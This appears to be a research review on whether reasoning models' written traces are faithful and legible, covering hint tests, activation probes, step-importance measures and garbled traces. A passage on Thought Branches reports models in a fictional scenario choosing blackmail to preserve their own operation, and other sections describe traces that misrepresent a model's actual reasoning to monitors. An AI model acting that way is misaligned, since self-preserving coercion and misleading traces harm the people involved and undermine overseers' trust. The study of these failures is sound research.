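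One early editing test compared a model's answers with and without a trace, and treated a difference as a sign that the model depended on the trace. Bentham, Stringham and Marasovic (2024) repeated it with three other families of models in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*. They corrected for models' preferences for particular options, because a weak model that favors option A will often choose A both times. The corrected measure was strongly correlated with accuracy (R² = 0.74, meaning that accuracy could account for 74% of its variation). A model that already knows the answer will give it with or without a trace, so a low score could mean that the questions were easy for the model, not that its traces were misleading.

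Tests that edit the reasoning are more useful when the answer depends on each step. Shen and colleagues compared several tests with experts' labels, and inserting mistakes agreed with the labels best on algebra problems for two of the four models. On factual questions, the edit often changed a step that the answer didn't depend on. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that most faithfulness tests judge a whole model or response. To find out which steps matter, researchers have to regenerate the trace many times from each step instead.

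### Looking for the answer inside the model

Researchers can also try to predict the answer from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did this for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They compared three ways of predicting the final answer partway through a trace:

- A probe, which is a small program they had trained to predict the model's final answer from its activations.
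- Forced answering, in which they cut off the trace and made the model choose an option immediately.
- A monitor, another language model that read the trace so far and reported which answer it had settled on, if any.

On MMLU exam questions, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, long before the monitor could find an answer in the text. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, even though the probe had given one option a probability of over 90% before the trace began.

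On the harder science questions in GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the gap between how fast the probe and the monitor improved, where 0 means they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS-120B, it fell less, from 0.435 on MMLU to 0.227 on GPQA. Larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family tended to have a predictable answer earlier, probably because they know more.

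Being able to predict a model's answer before it finishes reasoning doesn't necessarily mean the model has settled on that answer. A probe might detect a strong first guess that the model is still checking, and forcing an answer makes the model compute one on the spot. In one example about Python, the probe first predicted the answer for Python 2. The prediction changed when the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, so the written reasoning seems to have corrected a mistake.

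On the easy questions, though, most of the later text made little difference. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original performance. The written argument might still be a good justification for the answer, but the trace misrepresents how uncertain the model was. A reader could easily mistake a long comparison of options for evidence that the model had weighed them.

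### Whether faithful traces read differently

None of these studies had people or LLM judges rate the traces' readability, so none shows whether faithful traces are easier or harder to read than unfaithful ones. Several measured something related to readability, but their results don't suggest that more readable text is more faithful.

Findings conflict on whether unfaithful reasoning traces are longer than faithful ones. Chen and colleagues found that they tended to be, but Arcuschin and colleagues found practically no correlation between length and unfaithfulness (r = 0.009). Young found no consistent pattern either, but he compared typical lengths across models rather than comparing faithful and unfaithful traces from the same model.

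Hesitation in a trace might be a sign that the written reasoning helped produce the answer. Boppana and colleagues found that on MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization more than twice as often per step in ordinary traces as in those where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. But these changes of mind in the text did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction, so a single "wait" is weak evidence that the model was really reconsidering its answer. Roytburg and colleagues count backtracking against a trace's readability, so a score like theirs could penalize text that reflects real uncertainty.

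A final answer can also be less informative than its trace. Young searched traces and final answers for keywords related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Final answers are usually shorter, which may explain part of the gap. Arcuschin and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet about the release dates of two films. Uncertainty appeared in 32% of its traces but none of its final answers.

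Shen and colleagues tested whether an LLM judge could identify unfaithful traces from the text. Two experts labeled over 1,000 traces from four models, and the judges tried to reproduce those labels. A judge that considered the whole trace had F1 scores from 0.42 to 0.79, depending on the model and the questions. Across the full set, labeling every trace as unfaithful would score 0.49, and labeling only those with wrong answers would score 0.52. The judges' better scores are clearly above these two baselines, but their worst are not.

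A judge could appear to detect unfaithful reasoning when it is mainly detecting wrong answers, because wrong answers are more common among traces labeled unfaithful. The experts marked 52% of traces with wrong answers as unfaithful, compared with 23% of those with right answers. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that about 69% of the traces labeled unfaithful in an annotated benchmark had wrong answers.

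The larger problem is that the experts, like the judge, had only the text. They looked for signs such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations, and the judge's instructions described similar ones. One trace includes the explanation that "coma" comes from a Greek word for deep sleep and so did not originally stand for a phrase. The experts marked this trace as unfaithful because it supposedly reversed its earlier reasoning without explanation, which is a complaint about coherence. The agreement between the judge and the experts shows that both react to similar features of the text, but not that either can tell how the model reached its answer.

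Shen and colleagues also tested whether fluency agreed with these expert labels. Their stand-in for fluency was perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. Agreement was close to chance, with Cohen's kappa ranging from −0.11 to 0.06 (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Perplexity is a crude measure of readability, but this is the closest any of these studies came to comparing readability with faithfulness.

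Judges can also miss gaps in text that reads smoothly. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) uses "faithfulness" to mean that the steps are valid and complete, so its test does not cover hidden causes of the answer. Mittal and Arike started with 450 math solutions in which people had approved every step, and planted one illogical step in each. Three LLM judges reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions, but also in 40% to 55% of the originals. When Mittal and Arike removed 70% of the steps from the middle part of each solution, the judges still rated completeness at about 3 out of 4 on average. The researchers suspect that the judges took surface coherence as a sign that nothing was missing.

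## Checking whether readers can tell which steps mattered

Even when a trace helped to produce an answer, some of its steps may have mattered much more than others. Someone who reads a trace to find a bug or follow an argument has to guess which ones, usually from the text alone. To test such guesses, researchers change or regenerate parts of a trace and measure how much each step affects what the model does next. They then show the text to a person or an LLM judge and compare the steps that reader picks as important with the measurements.

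### Asking people

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people could tell which steps mattered. They used 30 traces in which DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solved 15 grade-school math problems, and treated each sentence as a step. To find out whether a sentence depended on an earlier one, they deleted only the earlier sentence and had the model write the later one again. The model always picked its most probable next token, so any difference came from the deletion. They had another language model rate how similar the old and new sentences were, and used only the clear cases.

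In one question, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences would change the target if deleted. As a hint, they saw the start of the sentence that the model wrote after the deletion. The right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although another option restates the problem, including the 60 meters, and looks like the obvious choice.

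Eighty people answered 50 such questions. All had at least a bachelor's degree and spoke English as their first language, and the best scorers earned a bonus. They scored 29% on average, and guessing would give 25%. The highest score was 48%. People with a background in science or technology did no better than others, and neither did people who spent longer on a question.

Agreement among participants helped only a little. On 25 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option. These majority choices were right 42% of the time according to the paper's abstract, but 40% according to its results section. The 40% figure is probably correct because it equals exactly 10 out of 25.

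The average also hides a large difference between the models. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. DeepSeek-R1's traces may be easier to interpret, but each model supplied only about 25 questions, so a few unusual questions could account for much of the gap.

### What deleting a sentence can show

These scores are good evidence that people cannot predict the effect of deleting a sentence, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand the reasoning, because many of the deletions changed only its wording or order. In one question, deleting "First, let me break down the problem into parts" led the model to write nearly the same sentence, "Let me break it down step by step". In another, the original sentence finds 25% of 16 by dividing by 4, and the replacement starts multiplying by 0.25 instead.

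Some effects would be almost impossible to foresee. In one trace, deleting the opening "Okay, let's see" changed what the model wrote 17 sentences later. It began to state its conclusion instead of writing "Wait, is that right?" In their paper on the whiteboard comparison, Levy and colleagues suggest that a phrase about reconsidering might encode something else for the model. A simpler explanation is that the two continuations were almost equally likely. If "Wait" had a probability of 50.1% and "Therefore" 49.9%, almost any edit could reverse their order, and this test would treat that reversal the same as a change from 99% to 1%.

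The test also didn't measure whether a deletion changed the final answer. The problems were easy enough that both models solved every one, so they might often have still reached the right answer after a deletion.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that researchers should sample many continuations, partly because models often restate a deleted idea later. They regenerated the text until the idea stopped reappearing, then measured how the outcome changed. In one fictional scenario, four models sometimes chose to blackmail someone who threatened their continued operation. Removing sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" hardly affected whether the models chose blackmail, even though these sentences look like the motive. They were also the easiest kind to remove. Removing sentences in which the models planned the threat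 had more effect. Many readers would probably have misjudged which sentences mattered, though Macar and colleagues did not test this.

### How far a step moves the answer

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured each step's effect on the final answer. They use a quantity from reinforcement learning called advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the question and all the text before a step, and a is the step itself. V(s) is the chance that the model will reach its original final answer if it continues from just before the step, and Q(s, a) is the chance if it continues from just after. The original answer can be right or wrong. (The researchers also calculated a version that uses the correct answer instead.)

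To estimate these chances, they had the model write 50 continuations from each point in the trace. If 20 of the 50 continuations from just before a step reach the original answer, and 35 of the 50 from just after it do, the step's advantage is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. A negative advantage means the step made the original answer less likely. The model only continues from text it wrote itself, because this method doesn't require deleting or rewriting any sentences.

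One of their traces, for a competition geometry problem, contains two similar expressions of doubt. Step 220 mentions a possible error in the problem's setup and a plan to check for it. Step 305 mentions a possible error in the coordinates of point A. Step 220 had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, which was correct. Step 305 exposed a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

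A careful reader might find the second doubt more promising because it is about a specific possible error, but would have to check the coordinates to know whether the doubt was right. Even then, the reader could not tell from the text how likely the model was to find the mistake some other way.

### Telling a jump from noise

Fifty continuations give only a rough estimate. When the true chance is 50%, the estimate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 10. A step with no effect could easily seem to change the chance by 10 points, and in a trace with hundreds of steps, many would wrongly appear to matter.

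Du and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the chance stays level for a while and then jumps. Suppose the counts at eight successive points are 24, 27, 25, 26, 46, 48, 47 and 47 out of 50. A changepoint test divides this series after the fourth count, because the rate is steady on each side. It can then compare 102 out of 200 with 188 out of 200, which is far more reliable than comparing 26 out of 50 with 46 out of 50. The researchers call the step at such a jump consequential if it meets three conditions:

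1. The test detects a change, using a threshold at which no more than 2% of simulated traces without any jump would show one.
2. The probability that the change is larger than 10 percentage points is at least 95%.
3. The evidence points to that step alone and not also to its neighbors.

The test found 17,310 changes in the chance of reaching the original answer, and 7,563 met all three conditions. To check these, the researchers split the continuations in half and ran the method on one half. Depending on the model, 97% to 99% of the steps it picked also passed in the other half. When they tested each step separately, only 10% to 36% of the picked steps passed in the other half.

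Consequential steps were rare, making up 1.8% of steps in the main test set, which came from Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off. One reason is that many answers were nearly certain from the start, especially on easy problems, so no step could make them much more likely. Another is that the definition ignores small effects. In simulations, the method found 96% of 30-point jumps but only about half of 15-point jumps. It also often mistook gradual change for a jump. When the simulated rise was spread evenly over ten steps, the method identified one of them as a jump 67% of the time.

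A different measure also suggests that few steps have a large effect. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly changed the numbers in a step and made the model answer immediately. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. Suppose changing a step lowers the model's confidence in its original answer from 95% to 90% in the first case, and from 40% to 5% in the second. The step's score is the average of the two drops, (0.05 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.20.

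On AIME problems, only 6.4% of one 7-billion-parameter model's steps scored above 0.3. For the much larger Kimi-K2.6, on an easier set of problems, about 35% of steps scored 0.005 or less. Removing the lower-scoring half of the steps from another large model's traces mostly preserved its accuracy, so the scores seem to identify text the model can do without. The low-scoring steps included some self-checks that looked useful.

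### What judges and critics could recover

Du and colleagues then tested whether language models could identify the consequential steps by reading. They gave each judge the question, the correct answer, the whole trace and one step, and asked it to estimate the step's advantage from −1 to 1. They defined advantage and told the judges that most steps have little effect, so misunderstanding the task is unlikely to explain a poor result. The researchers also trained critics, versions of the same models fine-tuned on measured traces to predict, at each point, the chance of reaching the answer.

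The researchers used a precision-recall score, which depends on how high the judge ranks the consequential steps among all the steps. Ordinary accuracy would be useless here, because a judge that called every step unimportant would be right about 98% of the time. For each consequential step, they calculated what share of the steps ranked at or above it were consequential. The score is roughly the average of those shares. If a trace has two consequential steps and the judge ranks them 1st and 10th, the shares are 1/1 and 2/10, so the score is 0.6. If it ranks them 20th and 50th, the shares are 1/20 and 2/50, so the score is 0.045.

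Even a reader who knew the true advantages perfectly would not score 1, because the labels come from a limited number of continuations. To find an achievable ceiling, the researchers used the measurements from half of the continuations to predict the labels from the other half.

| What ranked the steps | Traces | Precision-recall score |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | All | About 0.02 |
| Best untrained judge | All | 0.065 |
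| Trained critics | Right answers | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| Trained critics | Wrong answers | 0.28 to 0.30 |
| Achievable ceiling | All | About 0.6 |

The best untrained judge did better than chance but reached only a ninth of the ceiling. The smallest judge was hardly better than chance. Training helped a lot on traces with wrong answers. Of the top 0.5% of steps that the trained critics picked out in those traces, 55% to 60% were consequential, about as many as the ceiling allows. On traces with right answers, only 8% to 16% of their picks were consequential.

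A critic could therefore help find where a failed trace went wrong, though its user would first need to know that the answer was wrong. The researchers note that in wrong traces, the consequential step is often the one that announces the answer, perhaps because the model made up an answer at the end. Part of the critic's success may therefore come from picking out such steps without understanding the mistake.

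Larger critics did no better than small ones on the main test. The text might contain little information about advantage beyond what the small critics found, or the critics might have needed more training data. Some information is bound to be missing from the text, though, because advantage also depends on the model. A sentence that helps a weak model recover from a mistake might have no effect on a strong model that would have noticed the mistake anyway.

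### Necessary steps with no advantage

A step can have zero advantage and still be essential to the argument. Du and colleagues make this point with logical expressions. For example, take "(true or false) and (not false)". A model might work it out in three steps:

1. "True or false" is true.
2. "Not false" is true.
3. "True and true" is true.

The first two steps are both logically necessary, because if either came out false, the answer would be false. But if the model gets this kind of problem right every time, its chance of reaching the right answer is 100% before and after each step, so every step has an advantage of zero. A reader who says the answer depends on the second step is right about the logic, even though writing that step did not change what the model was going to answer.

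A formula in the paper relates the two ideas. If a step has advantage A and the model writes it with probability π, the difference in the chance of success between writing it and writing something else is A / (1 − π). Suppose the model evaluates "not false" correctly 90% of the time, and always reaches the right answer when it does and never when it doesn't. The correct step raises the chance of success from 90% to 100%, so its advantage is 10 points. Compared with the alternative, it makes a difference of 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 points. At 99% reliability, the advantage falls to 1 point but the difference is still 100. The researchers did not measure this difference because it is hard to decide when two differently worded steps count as the same.

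The content of a written step can strongly affect a model's final answer on simple lookup problems. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave models lists of made-up facts and questions that required two to six lookups, with the result of each lookup written as a step. They then replaced the result in one step with another name from the list. If the model used the written steps, its final answer should change to one the researchers could predict. Qwen3-4B's answer changed as predicted in 88% of cases, and in 77% when they left the text unchanged and altered only the model's internal activations at that step.

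These results are evidence for trusting readable traces, since anyone who took the steps at face value would have predicted most of the changes. The advantage of these steps might still be small, because Qwen3-4B solved about 90% of the problems in the required format. The tasks were also artificial and the models small. For the even smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the figure from changing activations fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six.

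The difference between necessity and advantage also weakens one of Du and colleagues' conclusions. They looked for traces in which the model was likely to reach the right answer from every point, including the first. With thinking mode on, the share of such traces rose from 24% to 61%. They conclude that thinking helps because the model has effectively solved more problems before it begins its response. However, the chance of a right answer at the first step depends on everything the model might still write. A model that could not answer without writing 300 steps, but always carried them out correctly, would have a 100% chance at the first step.

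Forcing an immediate answer separates those cases. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) did this after every sentence, using only traces in which reasoning had clearly improved the model's answer. In most traces from the model it studied most closely, confidence jumped at a single sentence, so the reasoning before it did seem to matter. For GPT-OSS-20B, the jump came 43% to 68% of the way through the trace on average, depending on the task. The models often kept expressing doubt and rechecking afterwards, but this barely changed the answer. Changing half of the numbers in this later text still changed GPT-OSS-20B's answer 28% of the time, so the model had not stopped using it entirely.

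Which kind of step seems most important depends on how researchers measure importance. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tried two methods on the same 20 math traces. When they forced the model to answer immediately, calculations had the largest effect. When they let it continue 100 times with and without each sentence, plans and changes of mind had the largest effect. Both results make sense, because a plan can determine which calculation the model does, and the calculation supplies the number. Someone who asks a reader to find "the important steps" should therefore say which kind of importance they mean.

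### When a hint settles the answer

Du and colleagues also measured advantage in a hint test. They chose 100 online posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In each case, the online community had clearly decided that they were. Qwen3-1.7B judged each post twice with its thinking mode on. The second prompt added that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong.

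The share of traces with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it. The hint changed the model's answer for 58 posts. For another 37, the model's answer already matched the expert's without the hint, and consequential steps became much rarer in those traces too. The hint had apparently made the answer so likely that no single step could make it much more likely.

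In one hinted trace, the model argues back and forth for several paragraphs, then mentions the expert's opinion and agrees with it. An ordinary hint test would count this trace as faithful because it mentions the hint. A reader would probably pick that sentence as the decisive one, and would be right that the hint influenced the answer. But the sentence has almost no advantage, because the hint was already in the prompt. A step with a low advantage can therefore still be an honest and relevant explanation.

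A hint can also work through many small changes. Like Zaman and Srivastava, Macar and colleagues took traces that had followed a hint without mentioning it, and gave them back to the model with the hint removed. But they used increasingly long portions of each of 40 traces, and sampled 100 continuations from each portion. The chance of the hinted answer usually rose gradually, without jumping at any one sentence. Hinted traces also contained the word "Wait" 30% less often. A reader would therefore often find no single sentence where the hint took effect, and part of the evidence would be doubts that the model never wrote down.

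### What the studies cover and what the method costs

Most of the evidence comes from math problems and models with publicly available weights. Du and colleagues measured advantages in models with up to 8 billion parameters. They found the same pattern in the 8-billion-parameter model as in the 1.7-billion-parameter one, but they did not test a leading model. With thinking mode on, consequential steps were even rarer, at about 0.5%, and the critics fell further below the ceiling.

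Neither of the two main studies tested whether people can tell which steps affect the final answer. Levy and colleagues tested people only on what determines a later sentence, while Du and colleagues measured effects on the final answer but used only language models as readers. The studies also didn't compare clear traces with confusing ones, so important steps might be easier to find in more readable traces.

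Measuring advantage takes a lot of computation. A trace of 100 steps needs about 5,000 continuations, which is as much text as 2,500 complete traces if the continuations average half the length of the trace. Without pooling neighboring steps, detecting a 10-point jump would take about 392 continuations at each point instead of 50. Thinking traces can have over 1,000 steps, and the researchers left out those with more than 600 because they would take too much computation. The method also requires resuming the model from any point in its trace, which people cannot do when a company shows them only a summary.

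## Checking whether unreadable reasoning can still be useful

Most people can't follow the number row for 16/64, yet it records the count that leads to 1/4. Rejecting unreadable traces assumes that sound reasoning seldom looks like this. If models often write such text, low readability is poor evidence of bad reasoning.

Researchers usually call a stretch of text useful if the model does worse without it. Useful text can still contain invalid steps. Reasoning can also be unreadable to a person but clear to another model.

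### Garbled traces before readable answers

METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models, have seen OpenAI models write phrases such as "parted disclaim marinade" in a trace and then give a readable answer, according to *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a post about attempts to reproduce this behavior. Outside researchers mostly look for it in open models because they cannot see OpenAI's raw traces.

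*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) is the best-known search for unreadable reasoning. Jose had GPT-4o grade traces from 14 reasoning models, giving higher scores to less legible text. Models other than Claude sometimes wrote garbled traces before giving readable final answers. Levy and colleagues suggest that such a contrast arises because developers train the final answer for people to read, while the trace only has to support the answer.

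Jose also tested whether the illegible text was useful. He cut off the traces of QwQ-32B, an open model, where they started to become illegible, and made the model answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%. But the drop reflects the loss of everything after the cut, including any readable text. If a 1,000-token trace becomes illegible at token 400, cutting it there removes any readable calculation that comes later, as well as the computation the model would have done while writing the other 600 tokens. Cutting readable traces at the same points would show how much of the drop comes from stopping early.

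The 53% drop also doesn't show that garbled text works better than plain text, because the comparison is with a shorter trace, not a clearer one. Jose's other test addresses that question more directly. He sampled 100 answers to each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness. Many individual questions did show a correlation, with accuracy rising with legibility on some and falling on others, though some of these correlations would appear by chance among 100 questions.

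### The same model on another provider

Anyone can download an open model, but many researchers pay a hosting provider to run it. Providers choose their own software and settings, and a bad setup can make a model produce nonsense that its developer's version would not.

The blogger nostalgebraist suspected that this had happened to Jose's DeepSeek-R1 traces, and reran the experiment in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. The rerun used Jose's code, the same 100 GPQA questions with three attempts at each, and GPT-4o as the grader. Only the provider changed, from Targon to Novita. Both providers apparently stored the model's weights as 8-bit numbers, so the difference in precision Jose had suspected does not explain the results.

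| | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from Novita scored above 5, and the Novita average was 2.30, as rounded in the rerun's summary. Jose's paper reports a Targon average of 4.30, with 29.4% of traces scoring 7 or more, but nostalgebraist could not reproduce the 29.4% figure from Jose's files.

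The model also answered better on Novita. With about 300 attempts on each provider, the gain in correct answers could be chance, but the drop in incorrect ones is about three standard errors if the attempts are independent. On questions whose Targon traces averaged 7 or more for illegibility, 78% of Targon's answers were incorrect, compared with 48% of Novita's. This gap probably overstates the difference between the providers, because it covers only the questions where Targon's output was least legible. Still, if the garbled text had been a private language that helped the model reason, losing it should not have improved the answers.

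Jose called the rerun "pretty convincing" and agreed that bad hosting had contaminated his results. He still thinks illegible reasoning may help a model, even if other reasoning would help it more. nostalgebraist replied that the rerun was evidence only that the garbled text was worse than readable text, not that it was worse than no reasoning. Nobody had tested whether the garbled text in the Targon traces was worse than no reasoning.

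*What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports a second rerun, which also found no garbled R1 traces. The trace with the highest illegibility score was a long, indecisive but understandable attempt at a chemistry problem. The grader gave Jose's original traces much the same scores as before, so a change in the grader doesn't explain the difference. However, both reruns used Novita, so they are not independent evidence about how R1 behaves across providers. DeepSeek's own service would have been the best reference, but it no longer offered R1.

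A researcher who finds garbled traces should therefore check the serving setup first. Jose said he should have run capability tests on several providers to find out which were serving the model properly. It also helps to record which provider handled each request and to check the final answers for nonsense, since nostalgebraist had seen faulty setups garble those too.

QwQ's traces from the second rerun, however, were as illegible as Jose's by GPT-4o's scores, or possibly more so. Hosting may therefore explain the R1 result but not every strange trace. It probably doesn't explain the phrases in OpenAI's models, since OpenAI runs those itself.

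### What the graders counted as illegible

A high illegibility score does not always mean a trace is garbled. When *What counts as illegible reasoning?* had several models grade the same QwQ traces with the same instructions, the models' scores differed considerably.

QwQ often switches into Chinese partway through a trace, which explains part of its measured illegibility. GPT-4o was much more likely to give a high illegibility score to traces with at least 100 Chinese characters. But when GPT-4o-mini translated a random sample of the non-English passages, it rated almost all of them coherent in context, so a bilingual person could have read those traces without much trouble.

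Traces with many phrases such as "Wait, maybe I messed up" also tended to get higher scores. These confused traces may be tiring to read, but they still have meaning. Both patterns are correlations, so harder questions could have caused some of the hesitation and high scores. Even so, the scores are best used to pick out traces for a person to read, not to count how many are truly unintelligible.

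### Why a trace might turn strange

Strange text has at least four possible explanations besides bad hosting, and each suggests a different test. The model might be using an efficient shorthand. Its language might have drifted because nothing in training corrected it. The text might be left over from training, where it happened to accompany right answers. Or it might hold a working state, information the model needs for later steps, in a form not meant for readers.

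| Explanation | What an experiment should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Efficient shorthand | Writing the text out in full keeps the accuracy but takes more tokens |
| Uncorrected drift | Separate training runs develop different habits, which need not save tokens |
| Leftover of training | Deleting the text leaves the accuracy about the same |
| Working state | Deleting or altering the text changes later steps or the answer |
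| Bad hosting | The text disappears on a properly configured provider |

Some of these can be true together. A drifted word can also be a shorthand, and either can carry a working state.

There is evidence that models can read shorthand that people cannot. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) describes work by Zhu and colleagues, who prompted models to compress text until people could not read it and found little effect on how well models could read it. This shows that such shorthand is possible, but not that reasoning models invent it during training. To check whether a piece of text is compressed, a researcher has to count tokens instead of letters, because a common word is often one token and an odd abbreviation of it may be two. Repeating the same strange word several times would be a poor way to save tokens.

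Strange text may be left over from outcome-based training, which reinforces everything in a successful attempt, useful or not. QwQ's drop in accuracy suggests that some of its strange text was useful, but the early cutoff makes this evidence weak. A better test would replace only the garbled words, with either a plain version or random words of the same length.

The working-state explanation comes from Levy and colleagues, whose program that added 10 to every number is an example. They point out that a state is made for the next step, while a log records past steps. They also cite studies in which models learned to write irrelevant reasoning and still gave accurate answers. Their paper offers a way of thinking about traces but no experiment of its own. It applies to readable traces as much as to garbled ones, so it explains how strange text could be useful but not why a model would start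 writing it.

### Evidence for uncorrected drift

Sullivan and Koller tested the drift explanation with proofs and small experiments. They define a model's language drift as its average KL divergence from human language:

LD(π) = E[KL(P‖π)]

Here P is the probability that a person would write a given trace and answer to a question, π is the model's probability of writing them, and E is the average over questions. The paper proves that supervised training, in which the model learns to copy example traces, puts an upper limit on this drift, while outcome-based training does not.

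For example, suppose a model can write a plain trace or a garbled one, and either leads to the right answer 90% of the time. The expected reward is 0.9 whether the model writes the plain trace 99% of the time or 1% of the time, so outcome-based training favors neither. Supervised training on the plain trace does favor it, because the penalty is −ln(probability of the plain trace), which is 0.01 at 99% and 4.6 at 1%. The theorem shows only that drift can happen.

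Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting the drift limits the highest reward a model can reach. Their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the trace, so the proof doesn't show that readable traces must reduce accuracy. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a model that never does is infinitely far from human language by this measure, however plainly it writes. They accept that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that if people can't solve a problem, a right answer after a typical human trace would mean that the words had changed their meaning. However, a model could instead write a correct argument that people would rarely think of but could still follow.

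The researchers trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school math, five times with each method. To measure legibility, they cut each trace at ten points, hid the question, and asked three other small models to guess the answer the trace was leading to. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

For Llama and Gemma, the readers guessed less well from the traces of models trained by reinforcement learning than from traces of models trained on examples. This held when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference. Sullivan and Koller think Qwen differed because it could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, while the other two had to learn something new. That is plausible, but the three models differ in many ways, so the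 result is only weak evidence that new tasks cause drift.

Separate runs of Llama and Gemma also had more trouble reading one another's traces after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, which suggests that each run's traces drifted in a different direction. This fits uncorrected drift better than it fits every run learning the same best shorthand, although different runs could also settle on different shorthands.

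One of the Llama traces confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. The words were ordinary English, so drift can mislead a reader without looking strange. None of the models produced traces as garbled as the worst ones from leading models. Sullivan and Koller compared the two training methods with each other, so part of the gap may exist because clear examples improved the supervised models' traces, not because reinforcement learning made the others worse.

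### Training on traces that people find hard to follow

Truly garbled text is an extreme case. More often, a trace makes sense but is long and tiring to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested whether such traces are useful for training other models.

Researchers trained two Llama and two Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to answer questions about which events in a person's life happened at the same time. The training examples came with one of four kinds of trace: DeepSeek-R1's own, GPT-4o-mini's summaries of those, GPT-4o-mini's explanations of R1's answers, or short traces that a program built from the relevant facts in a way that guaranteed they were correct. Separate groups of 25 people each saw five traces of one kind and rated them from 1 to 5.

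| Kind of trace | Easy to follow each step | Mental demand | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.46 | 4.65 | Highest for three of the four models |
| Summary | 4.54 | 2.87 | In between |
| Explanation | 4.28 | 2.92 | In between |
| Built by a program | 4.84 | 2.31 | Among the lowest |

(The paper calls these ratings medians, but 25 people giving whole-number ratings could not produce a median of 3.46, so they are probably averages. It also gives the number of participants as 125 in one place and 100 in another.)

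The traces that people found hardest to follow were therefore usually the best training material, and the easiest were among the worst. This is good evidence that people's ratings poorly predict what will help a model learn, but it isn't evidence that being hard to read helps. R1's traces were also longer and probably contained more intermediate work, while the summaries had to stay under 100 words. A fairer test of readability would be to rewrite R1's traces clearly without shortening them or removing steps.

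Participants rated even R1's traces above the middle of the scale, so they found them harder to follow but still intelligible. The study also measured what other models learned from the traces, but did not test whether R1 needed them in that form. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should stop expecting one text to serve both purposes and produce separate explanations for users. Those explanations would be easier to read, but their faithfulness would have to be tested separately.

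### Whether a weaker model can use the trace

Roytburg and colleagues' transfer utility measure tests whether a small model can finish a problem when given part of a stronger model's reasoning trace. They used only problems that all 12 of the stronger models had solved, so a low score can't be due to the stronger model getting the answer wrong.

GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81%, but ranked eleventh for first-order transfer utility. OpenReasoning-32B was only 58% accurate but ranked second. The paper's abstract generalizes from cases like these to the claim that the traces of the highest-performing models rank lowest. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy at 70%, ranked first and third for transfer utility.

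Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, with a 95% interval from −0.42 to −0.36. That interval is far too narrow if the result is meant to apply to other models. Treating the 12 models as the sample gives an interval of roughly −0.79 to 0.24, and the overall ranks in their table give a correlation of only about −0.17. It is safer to conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to how useful a model's trace will be to a weaker model.

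Longer traces tended to be more useful to the small models (correlation of 0.68), although people often find them more tiring. GPT-OSS-120B's traces may score badly because they omit steps the model can do without writing them down.

There is also evidence in favor of this kind of legibility. Roytburg and colleagues planted errors in some traces and asked small models to judge whether each trace was correct. On competition math, when the small model Phi-3-Mini flagged a trace as wrong, it was more often right if the trace came from a model with higher transfer utility. With planted errors, the correlation between transfer utility and how often these flags were right was 0.90, or 0.84 after adjusting for length. With natural errors it was 0.87, but only 0.48 after adjusting for length.

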